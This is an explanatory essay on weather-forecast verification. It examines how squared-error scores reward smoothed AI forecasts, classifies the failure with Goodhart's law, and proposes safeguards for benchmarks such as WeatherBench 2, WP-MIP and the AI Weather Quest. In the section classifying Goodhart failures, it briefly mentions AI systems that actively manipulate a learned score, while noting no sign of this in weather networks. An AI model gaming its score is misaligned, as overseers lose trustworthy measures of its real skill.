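Raeth and Ludwig (2025) studied this with real forecasts in *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective*. They compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with ArchesWeatherGen, an AI ensemble that uses a diffusion model. Each ensemble had 50 members, and the test covered European forecasts for 2021, up to 15 days ahead. Raeth and Ludwig found no weather-related decisions with an existing cost formula, so they devised three of their own.

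In the frost task, a farmer decides whether to protect a crop that dies below a certain temperature and is safe three degrees above it. The heat task has the same form, but the decision is whether to protect people from dangerous heat. In the wind task, the operator of an offshore wind farm promises one of ten levels of power or switches the turbines off, and pays a penalty for any shortfall. None of these losses grows with the square of the forecast error, so the mean isn't generally the best forecast for these users.

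The two ensembles had about the same CRPS for temperature. In the frost task, ArchesWeatherGen did better for crops that die only at very low temperatures, but its lead shrank or reversed for more sensitive crops. In the heat task, its results improved as the danger threshold rose and were better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe. For wind one day ahead, the lead time that matters most for power trading, it had a slightly worse CRPS but led to slightly lower costs.

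The study's main measure is the cost gap, the difference between the cost a user expects from the forecast and the cost she then incurs. Raeth and Ludwig averaged the absolute gap across forecasts, which rewards overconfidence. Suppose frost costs a farmer 7 if the crop is unprotected, unnecessary protection costs 3, and the true chance of frost is 20%. The farmer does best not to protect the crop.

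| Stated chance of frost | Cost she expects | Average cost incurred | Average cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (correct) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.24 |
| 0% | 0 | 1.4 | 1.40 |

Both forecasts lead to the same decision and costs, but the false one has the smaller cost gap. Exaggerated rain probabilities scored better on absolute error for the same reason. ArchesWeatherGen's temperature forecasts had too little spread, so the cost gap may have made them look better than they were.

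The costs incurred are a safer guide, because a farmer who knows the true probabilities can't expect to save money by acting on different ones. The cost patterns were similar in the frost and heat tasks, though less clear for heat. Raeth and Ludwig also used a different reference for each ensemble, ECMWF's analysis for the physics-based one and reanalysis for ArchesWeatherGen, which could account for some of the differences. The results moderately support the idea that the better-scoring forecast may not be the better one for a particular user. They can't show whether smoothing leads to worse decisions, because the study included no smoothed single forecasts.

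### What kind of Goodhart failure is this?

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a metric can break its connection with the goal behind it. The wind examples in the table come from that paper.

| Kind | How the connection breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the metric also selects for the difference between the metric and the goal | The best of 50 similar models in one test year was partly lucky |
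| Extremal | Optimisation leads to cases unlike those in which people observed the connection | Wind gauges read too low in winds beyond their design limit |
| Causal | Acting on the system changes the relationship between metric and goal | Windmills slow the wind that made the site attractive |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the metric | A forecaster reports false probabilities to earn a bonus |

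Smoothing best fits the extremal kind of Goodhart's law. For a forecast with realistic variability, the expected squared error is $2-2\rho$, so a lower error always means a higher correlation with the real weather. Squared error was therefore a good guide to skill until training produced forecasts with much less variability. A realistic forecast with a correlation of 0.60 has an error of 0.80, the same as an optimally damped forecast with a correlation of only 0.45.

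Manheim and Garrabrant call this form of extremal Goodhart "model insufficiency". A simplified rule works at first because what it leaves out hardly varies in the cases people have seen. The rule that lower error means more skill leaves out the forecast's variability.

Squared error still ranks forecasts by correlation if every competitor damps its forecasts optimally, because each forecast's error is then $1-\rho^2$. The ranking goes wrong when only some forecasts are damped.

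Damping fits the regressional kind of Goodhart's law only in part. Selecting for low squared error selects for damping as well as skill, but Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model treats the difference between metric and goal as random noise. Testing on ten more years of weather would expose a model that had scored well by luck, but a damped model would keep its advantage. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that the regressional kind is the easiest to beat because one can use Bayes' theorem to discount a good score for luck, but this would not correct for damping.

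Multiplying a finished forecast by 0.6 resembles "metric manipulation", one of Manheim and Garrabrant's causal cases, in which someone changes the metric without affecting the goal. Their example is a teacher who alters test scores. Training a network is harder to classify because it also teaches the network to predict the weather.

Smoothed forecasts don't fit the adversarial kind of failure well, because it requires an agent with goals of its own. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which discusses these kinds of failure in AI systems trained on a learned score, uses the adversarial label only for a system that actively manipulates its score, and there is no sign that weather networks do this. A developer could be the adversarial agent by choosing squared error to top a league table, knowing that users needed realistic maps. But GraphCast's developers reported the blurring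 themselves and tested how much it affected their comparison.

Smoothing can arise without anyone intending it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's account, the regressional and extremal kinds of Goodhart's law need only selection pressure, which training supplies. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) distinguishes between a metric being only loosely tied to its goal and people gaming the difference, and the loose tie is enough to produce smoothing.

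How much harm a smoothed forecast does depends on the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising a metric is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. Uniform damping is useless if the goal is a high correlation with the real weather, because it leaves the correlation unchanged, but it is harmful if the goal is to warn people about record winds.

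## How can verification be designed so that a good score requires skill?

Squared error became a misleading measure of skill once some models in a comparison had learned to damp their forecasts and others hadn't. The organiser of a comparison can't control how developers train their models, but can decide what developers have to submit and how to score it. The seven safeguards below are roughly in the order an organiser would apply them. Each makes some of the known exploits harder, but has drawbacks and can fail.

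### 1. Say what the forecast is for

An organiser should first tell competitors what to submit, such as the mean of the possible outcomes or a probability for each of several ranges. Otherwise one kind of forecast can beat another simply because it suits the score better.

The public scorecard described in *How Metrics Are Computed*, which compares forecasts with measurements at weather stations, has this problem. It calculates an ensemble's RMSE from the mean of its members and a single forecast's RMSE from the forecast itself. If an ensemble is large and reliable, its mean has half the expected squared error of any one member, so its RMSE is 29% lower. The ensemble would therefore easily beat a single forecast that was as good as each of its members. The scorecard also includes the CRPS, which for a single forecast is just the absolute error, so the single forecast is at a disadvantage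 there too.

Organisers who rank different kinds of forecast separately give up a single league table. They also have to decide whose needs the evaluation serves. NSF NCAR, the US national centre for atmospheric research, is developing an evaluation called BEACON for decision-makers such as insurers, whose needs may differ from a farmer's. Telling developers what kind of forecast to submit has little effect if the score rewards a different kind. If an organiser asks for realistic maps but ranks them by squared error, developers still have a reason to submit the mean.

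### 2. Try to cheat the score

Before adopting a score, an organiser can test it on forecasts that ought to do badly. Agrawal, Carver and colleagues (2023) included one such forecast in *A Machine Learning Outlook*. They trained a neural network on squared error to correct forecasts from the US government's physics-based global model. For comparison, they also applied a Gaussian blur to the original forecasts, replacing each value with a weighted average of the values around it.

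Their example was Storm Darcy, which brought snow and high winds to north-western Europe in February 2021. In a five-day forecast of the total moisture in the air, the network lowered the RMSE by 0.28 kg/m² and the blur lowered it by 0.10 kg/m². The blur used no information about the storm, but its improvement was more than a third as large as the network's.

The network and the filter smoothed the map in different ways, so we can't conclude that a third of the network's improvement came from blurring. Agrawal and colleagues also measured blurriness by comparing each forecast's spectrum with that of the analysis, on a scale where higher values mean more blur. The original forecast scored 0.03, the network's 0.58 and the deliberately blurred one 0.88. This test of one storm and one variable shows that RMSE can reward blurring, but not how much it usually does.

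A tester should try several strengths of blur. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.6, damping a forecast to 0.6 of realistic variability lowered its squared error by 20%, but damping it to 0.2 left the error unchanged. A tester who tried only the stronger damping would have wrongly concluded that damping could not improve the score.

The ensemble mean is another useful test entry. WeatherBench 2 includes one as a baseline, and Google Research's *FAQ* for the benchmark describes it as unrealistic but often very good on scores for single forecasts. A win for the ensemble mean is harder to interpret than a win for a blurred forecast, because the mean may contain more information than a single run. A win for climatology is easier to interpret, because climatology contains no information about the particular day. Squared error can still rank it above a realistic forecast that has some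 skill.

These tests are easy to run, but they find only the tricks that the tester thinks of. Blurring forecasts would not have revealed that SEEPS can reward forecasting too much rain in dry climates, or that exaggeration lowers the information error. The test entries should therefore include exaggerated forecasts and forecasts with added noise.

### 3. Publish activity and spectra beside the error

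The first results of WP-MIP, the international model comparison, show why a low error alone isn't enough to establish skill. The AI model from the China Meteorological Administration had the lowest RMSE of any AI model for temperature at 500 hPa beyond day seven. But the energy spectra that McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues published for the ten-day wind forecasts show that it had lost energy even in waves about 8,000 km long, whereas the loss in the AI models generally began at about 2,000 km. Its developers had fine-tuned it on forecasts up to ten days long, and its output resembled an ensemble mean.

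The German weather service's AI model kept more energy than the other AI models, but its errors grew faster. WP-MIP's hybrid models had an RMSE 0.1–0.2 °C higher than that of the AI forecasts that guided them, apparently because the physics-based part restored smaller features. A ranking based on RMSE alone would penalize the hybrid models for this restored detail.

Calculating spectra requires full maps on a fine grid, which take a lot of storage. By July 2026 the WP-MIP archive held 31 terabytes, and its organisers had left out ensembles partly to keep the grid fine enough.

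A model can score well on activity and spectra by adding noise, so an organiser should also publish either the forecast's coherence with the analysis or the information and noise errors that Seegebrecht and colleagues calculate at each scale.

### 4. Judge on scores that were not the training loss

Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, ask whether it is circular to train and evaluate a model on the same score, and whether it is unfair to evaluate it on a different one. A different score would be unfair if the organiser had asked for the mean and then marked forecasts down for being smooth. But if the organiser has stated a purpose, any score that suits that purpose is a reasonable test, whether or not the developers trained on it.

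A different score may still reward hedging. Agrawal and colleagues trained versions of their network on squared error, absolute error, a measure resembling correlation, and a score that compares forecasts over neighbourhoods of several sizes. The results, averaged over the globe, did not differ significantly. Replacing RMSE with the anomaly correlation would also be a weak safeguard, because filtering out unpredictable features improves both scores.

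Checks of physical consistency, storm tracks or the cost of users' decisions are more independent of the training loss. Threshold-weighted scores can test extremes without rewarding constant false alarms. WP-MIP also plans to have working meteorologists judge rainfall forecasts without knowing which model produced them.

Human judgment is slow and hard to repeat, but it can find faults that no existing metric measures. Bröcker and colleagues want evaluations to include criteria on which AI models do badly, but acknowledge that it isn't clear how to find them systematically. Their example is rain over a desert, a kind of fault experienced people usually find by looking at maps.

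This safeguard weakens if developers can see the extra scores while choosing between versions of a model. If they keep the version that does best on those scores, they are optimising for them, even if they never train on them directly.

### 5. Verify against instruments

An AI model that learns from a reanalysis also learns its errors. Suppose a reanalysis is 1 °C too warm in a mountain valley. A model that copies it perfectly has no bias when scored against that reanalysis, while a physics-based model that predicts the valley's temperature correctly appears to be 1 °C too cold. If both were scored against a thermometer in the valley instead, the physics-based model would rank higher.

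The problem is more serious for rain. According to Google Research, ECMWF's analysis and reanalysis do not directly incorporate rainfall measurements, so their rainfall values partly reflect what the underlying model predicts. Google Research advises against judging rainfall forecasts with these data. WeatherBench 2 still publishes some rainfall scores based on them, mainly to demonstrate the method.

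Weather stations are unevenly spread, with few over the oceans, and each measures conditions at one spot rather than across a whole grid cell. Bröcker and colleagues point out that using such observations properly takes expertise that many AI researchers lack.

Verification against station data also rewards smoothing. Suppose local effects that no global model can predict add 0.10 to the squared error of every forecast. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, the realistic forecast's error would rise from 0.80 to 0.90 and the damped forecast's from 0.64 to 0.74, so the damped forecast's error would still be 0.16 lower.

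Observations can become training data too. Google trained WeatherNext 3 on several observational datasets, including IMERG, NASA's satellite-based rainfall estimates. WP-MIP plans to use IMERG as a rainfall reference. If a model trained on IMERG entered WP-MIP, IMERG would be a less independent test of that model than of models trained without it.

### 6. Allow everyone the same corrections

Raw physics-based forecasts lack the corrections that an AI model learns in training, so the organiser of a comparison should apply the same statistical correction to every forecast before scoring it, as Gneiting and colleagues do with their potential CRPS.

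MicroDuet, which uses machine learning to correct ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, shows how much such corrections can help. It led the rankings in the first two 13-week periods, from September 2025 to February 2026, of the AI Weather Quest, ECMWF's live competition for forecasts three and four weeks ahead. Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Weather Quest* that MicroDuet scored significantly better than ECMWF's own forecast for temperature, pressure and rainfall at both lead times.

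The best purely data-driven model showed few significant improvements over ECMWF's physics-based forecast except for rainfall. Comparing only these two would not have shown how much more useful the physics-based forecast becomes after correction.

A forecast's score also depends on its starting data. In WP-MIP, centres can submit one set of forecasts that starts from their own analysis and another that starts from ECMWF's. The German physics-based model normally has a higher RMSE than ECMWF's, but the difference disappeared when both started from ECMWF's analysis. This suggests that the German model's starting data caused most of the gap.

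Giving every model the same starting data may still favor some models. The Canadian and US AI models also improved between days three and seven when they started from ECMWF's analysis, but they had been trained partly on ECMWF analyses. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues warn that these models may do better with ECMWF data because it resembles their training data, not because it is more accurate. An AI model trained independently of ECMWF data would provide a better test.

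Statistical correction requires a long archive of past forecasts, preferably from an unchanged version of the model. Correcting each place separately also can't remove the advantage of a network that has learned to filter whole maps. The corrected scores measure what a forecast could offer after correction, which may not be what users currently receive.

### 7. Collect forecasts before the weather happens

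If a model trains on the test period, a good score may reflect memory. Testing on a separate period prevents this, but developers can still try many versions on past weather and submit the one that scores best. Suppose 20 versions are equally skilful, and their scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1%. On average, the version with the best score will seem about 1.9% better than it is.

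WeatherBench 2 tests models on past weather, including the year 2020. One of its entries, WeatherMesh 4, was trained on 1971–2019 and 2021–2023 and tested on 2020. Keeping the test year out of the training data doesn't limit how many versions a developer can try on 2020.

WP-MIP's test year, 2024, will also stop being useful as a test once models train on it, as McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues expect future models to do.

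The AI Weather Quest avoids this problem by collecting forecasts in real time. According to ECMWF's *Submitting Forecasts*, each forecast starts from data for a Thursday, and submissions close at the end of the following Sunday. The first forecast week begins 15 days later. To appear in the ranking for a 13-week period, a team must submit forecasts from the same model every week, so it can't skip difficult weeks.

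Luck can still affect the ranking. Each team may enter three models, and ECMWF ranks the team by its best one. If a team's three models were equally skilful and had independent errors in their scores, luck would raise the best score by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because all three models are scored on the same weather. ECMWF's *Terms and Conditions for the AI Weather Quest* allow each person to join only one team, which limits the number of attempts.

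The main drawback of live testing is that it produces cases slowly. A 13-week period contains only 13 forecasts for each lead time, and neighbouring weeks often have similar weather. Bröcker and colleagues warn that even evaluations covering one or a few years need careful interpretation. A test on past weather can cover far more cases, but repeated attempts are harder to prevent.

### How four real schemes compare

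None of the four main schemes applies every safeguard.

| Scheme | Forecasts tested | Main scores | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherBench 2 | Past years, including 2020 | RMSE in the headline tables; activity, spectra and CRPS elsewhere | Names no single best model |
| WP-MIP | 122 start dates in 2024 | RMSE and bias, with spectra; more tests in progress | The AI model with the lowest error after day seven was very smooth |
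| Operational WeatherBench | Live forecasts, scored daily | Standard metrics | WeatherNext 3 leads, according to Google |
| AI Weather Quest | Live forecasts, three and four weeks ahead | Skill score for probabilities | A corrected physics-based forecast led the first two periods |

*WeatherBench 2* publishes many of the measures that can reveal smoothing, but its headline tables rank models by global RMSE, so readers have to look further to find out whether a model near the top is too smooth. Google Research says no single metric suits every use and declines to name a best model.

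The company Brightband runs *Operational WeatherBench*, which publishes live rankings and open scoring tools. Live tests protect against training on the answers, but developers can still choose which results to publicise. Google cites Brightband's evaluation in calling WeatherNext 3 the most accurate global weather model to date. Brightband is independent of Google, but Google drew that broad conclusion itself. Bröcker and colleagues warn that forecast providers have an incentive to emphasise the variables, periods and measures on which they do best.

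The AI Weather Quest is the only one of the four that requires all competitors to submit probabilities. For each place, the organisers divide the weather of the past 20 years into five equally common ranges, and teams give a probability for each range. The ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for the chance that the weather falls below each boundary, so it is strictly proper. ECMWF then converts it to a skill score, in which climatology scores zero and a perfect forecast scores one.

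The way an organiser averages such a skill score can reintroduce hedging. Climatology gives each range a 20% chance. Its penalty is 1.2 if the outcome falls in the lowest or highest range, 0.6 in the ranges next to those, and 0.4 in the middle. Suppose the organiser divided each forecast's penalty by climatology's penalty for the same outcome and averaged the results. The same penalty would then count three times as much when the outcome was in the middle range as when it was in the lowest or highest. A forecaster with no information beyond climatology could state 11%, 22%, 33%, 22% and 11%, and expect a skill of 0.037 instead of zero.

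According to ECMWF's *Evaluation System*, the ranking for each period combines the scores from every week and place instead of averaging the weekly skill scores. Adding up the forecast's penalties and climatology's penalties separately before dividing removes nearly all of this incentive to hedge, because a single outcome then has little effect on climatology's total.

The Quest doesn't fully apply the safeguard of verifying against instruments. Its rankings for temperature, pressure and rainfall use an early release of ECMWF's reanalysis as the truth. ECMWF also compares forecasts with other datasets, including IMERG, but these don't affect the rankings. The score also treats each place separately, so it doesn't test whether the probabilities for different places are consistent with each other.

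The Quest's first results show that progress in a public competition is easy to misread. Five models beat climatology at both lead times in the first period, and seven did in the second. Talib and colleagues took this and the better scores among lower-ranked teams as a sign that teams were improving their models. In August 2026, a member of the Quest's advisory board asked how much of the improvement came from new participants. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) reports that the number of established models with positive scores stayed fairly stable, and that new models accounted for much of the growth. Skill was also particularly high in some periods, including recent heatwaves outside the tropics.

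For the period that began on 12 November 2026, ECMWF expanded the competition to include forecasts of tropical storm activity and of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a large area of tropical cloud and rain that moves eastward. Storm forecasts are scored against storm records instead of a reanalysis. ECMWF also planned to add regional scores and to show whether each model is data-driven, hybrid or a correction of another forecast. The first scores from the new period are due on 18 December.

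### Does a composite index help?

If one score is easy to exploit, an obvious response is to combine several. Garg and colleagues did this after finding that the ranking of their ten AI models changed with lead time and sometimes differed between RMSE and the anomaly correlation. Their Holistic Model Assessment Score combines six measures at three, five and 15 days.

Garg and colleagues also tested whether the choice of weights mattered. Across five sets of weights, the agreement between rankings was 0.97, where 1 means identical. The index is therefore a fairly stable summary of these ten models. But none of the developers had trained on it, so the test doesn't show what would happen if they did.

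A simple index shows the problem. Suppose an organiser adds a penalty for unrealistic variability to the squared error:

$$\text{index}=\sigma^2+1-2\sigma\rho+(1-\sigma)^2.$$

A lower score is better, and the last term is zero only when the forecast has realistic variability. The table gives the results for a correlation of 0.6.

| Forecast variability $\sigma$ | Squared error | Penalty | Index |
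|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| 1 (realistic) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

The variability that scores best is 0.8 under the index, compared with 0.6 under squared error. A developer can therefore still improve the score by 10% by lowering the forecast's variability from 1 to 0.8, without knowing more about the weather. If the penalty has weight $w$, the best variability is $(\rho+w)/(1+w)$. Tripling the penalty raises it from 0.8 to 0.9, but no finite weight makes it 1 unless the forecast is perfect.

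A minimum standard for variability can limit the damage more predictably. An organiser could rank models by squared error but admit only those with at least 95% of realistic variability. A developer would then do best to aim for exactly 95%, which would lower the squared error from 0.80 to about 0.76, a gain of less than 5% compared with 20% under squared error alone. However, a developer could meet the standard by adding noise or exaggerating some features, so the organiser would still need to check where the variability came from.

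Combining measures also requires a common scale. ForecastWatch's *awards methodology* converts each forecaster's error to a score out of 100, using results from a fixed set of past years. An error equal to the historical median scores 72, and one at the best 5% scores 92. Because the scale doesn't change, scores from different years are comparable. Developers can also see in advance how many points each improvement will earn, so they can concentrate on the measures where points are easiest to gain.

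Separate measures are harder to summarise in a headline than a composite score, but they show these trade-offs. A composite is most useful for summarising models whose developers did not optimise for it. If prizes or contracts depend on the composite, developers will probably start optimising for it.

### Should some metrics be secret?

Dueben and colleagues warned in June 2026 that the risk of overfitting, in both physics-based and AI models, will grow as evaluation has more influence on development. By overfitting they mean that a model does well on everything people test, so people trust it on things they haven't tested. The AI Weather Quest is already a mild example of evaluation shaping development. When ECMWF asked teams about their difficulties, one of the main ones was aligning their models with the competition's five ranges and its skill score.

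Keeping some metrics secret would make it harder to optimise for them. An organiser could announce RMSE, for example, and secretly check for missing small-scale energy. A developer who had smoothed the forecasts would do badly on the hidden check.

The drawback of keeping the metric secret is that forecasters need to know what to forecast. If the organiser hides the choice between squared and absolute error, two forecasters with the same knowledge can get different scores because one gave the mean and the other the median. This problem is much smaller in competitions for probability forecasts, where hedging is already hardest.

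Secrecy also makes results harder to check. Developers can't reproduce a hidden score, find a mistake in it, or tell whether the organiser chose it to favour a particular model. After the 2025 workshop, WMO reported a need for fair and transparent scores. Bröcker and colleagues favour open-source verification tools. They acknowledge, however, that standard test data can encourage overfitting and that it isn't clear how to avoid this while keeping comparisons fair.

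A secret metric also becomes less secret with use. If an organiser publishes a ranking after every submission, developers can optimise for the hidden score without seeing its formula, by trying different versions and keeping those that move up.

It is better to publish the purpose, the main score and the code, and to test forecasts on weather that hasn't happened yet. Then nobody can leak the answers, and anyone can check the calculation afterwards. Live competitions such as the Quest already do this. Testing on future weather prevents memorisation, but developers can still exploit a weakness in the published score, as they could with squared error.

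Researchers can look for such weaknesses by applying new tests to forecasts that developers can no longer change. WP-MIP lets centres add forecasts but not modify existing ones, and its verification teams are still developing their methods. The Quest also publishes its forecasts, and under the expanded rules ECMWF releases them as soon as submissions close. Anyone can then apply a test that the developers didn't know about and publish the method and the result.

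Choosing a test after the forecasts are made gives much of the benefit of a secret metric without hiding anything permanently. But people who have seen the forecasts may pick a test that favours the model they prefer. They should explain why the test suits the stated purpose and, as with any other score, first try it on blurred and exaggerated forecasts. Once they publish the test, developers can train the next generation of models on it, so verification teams will have to keep devising new tests.
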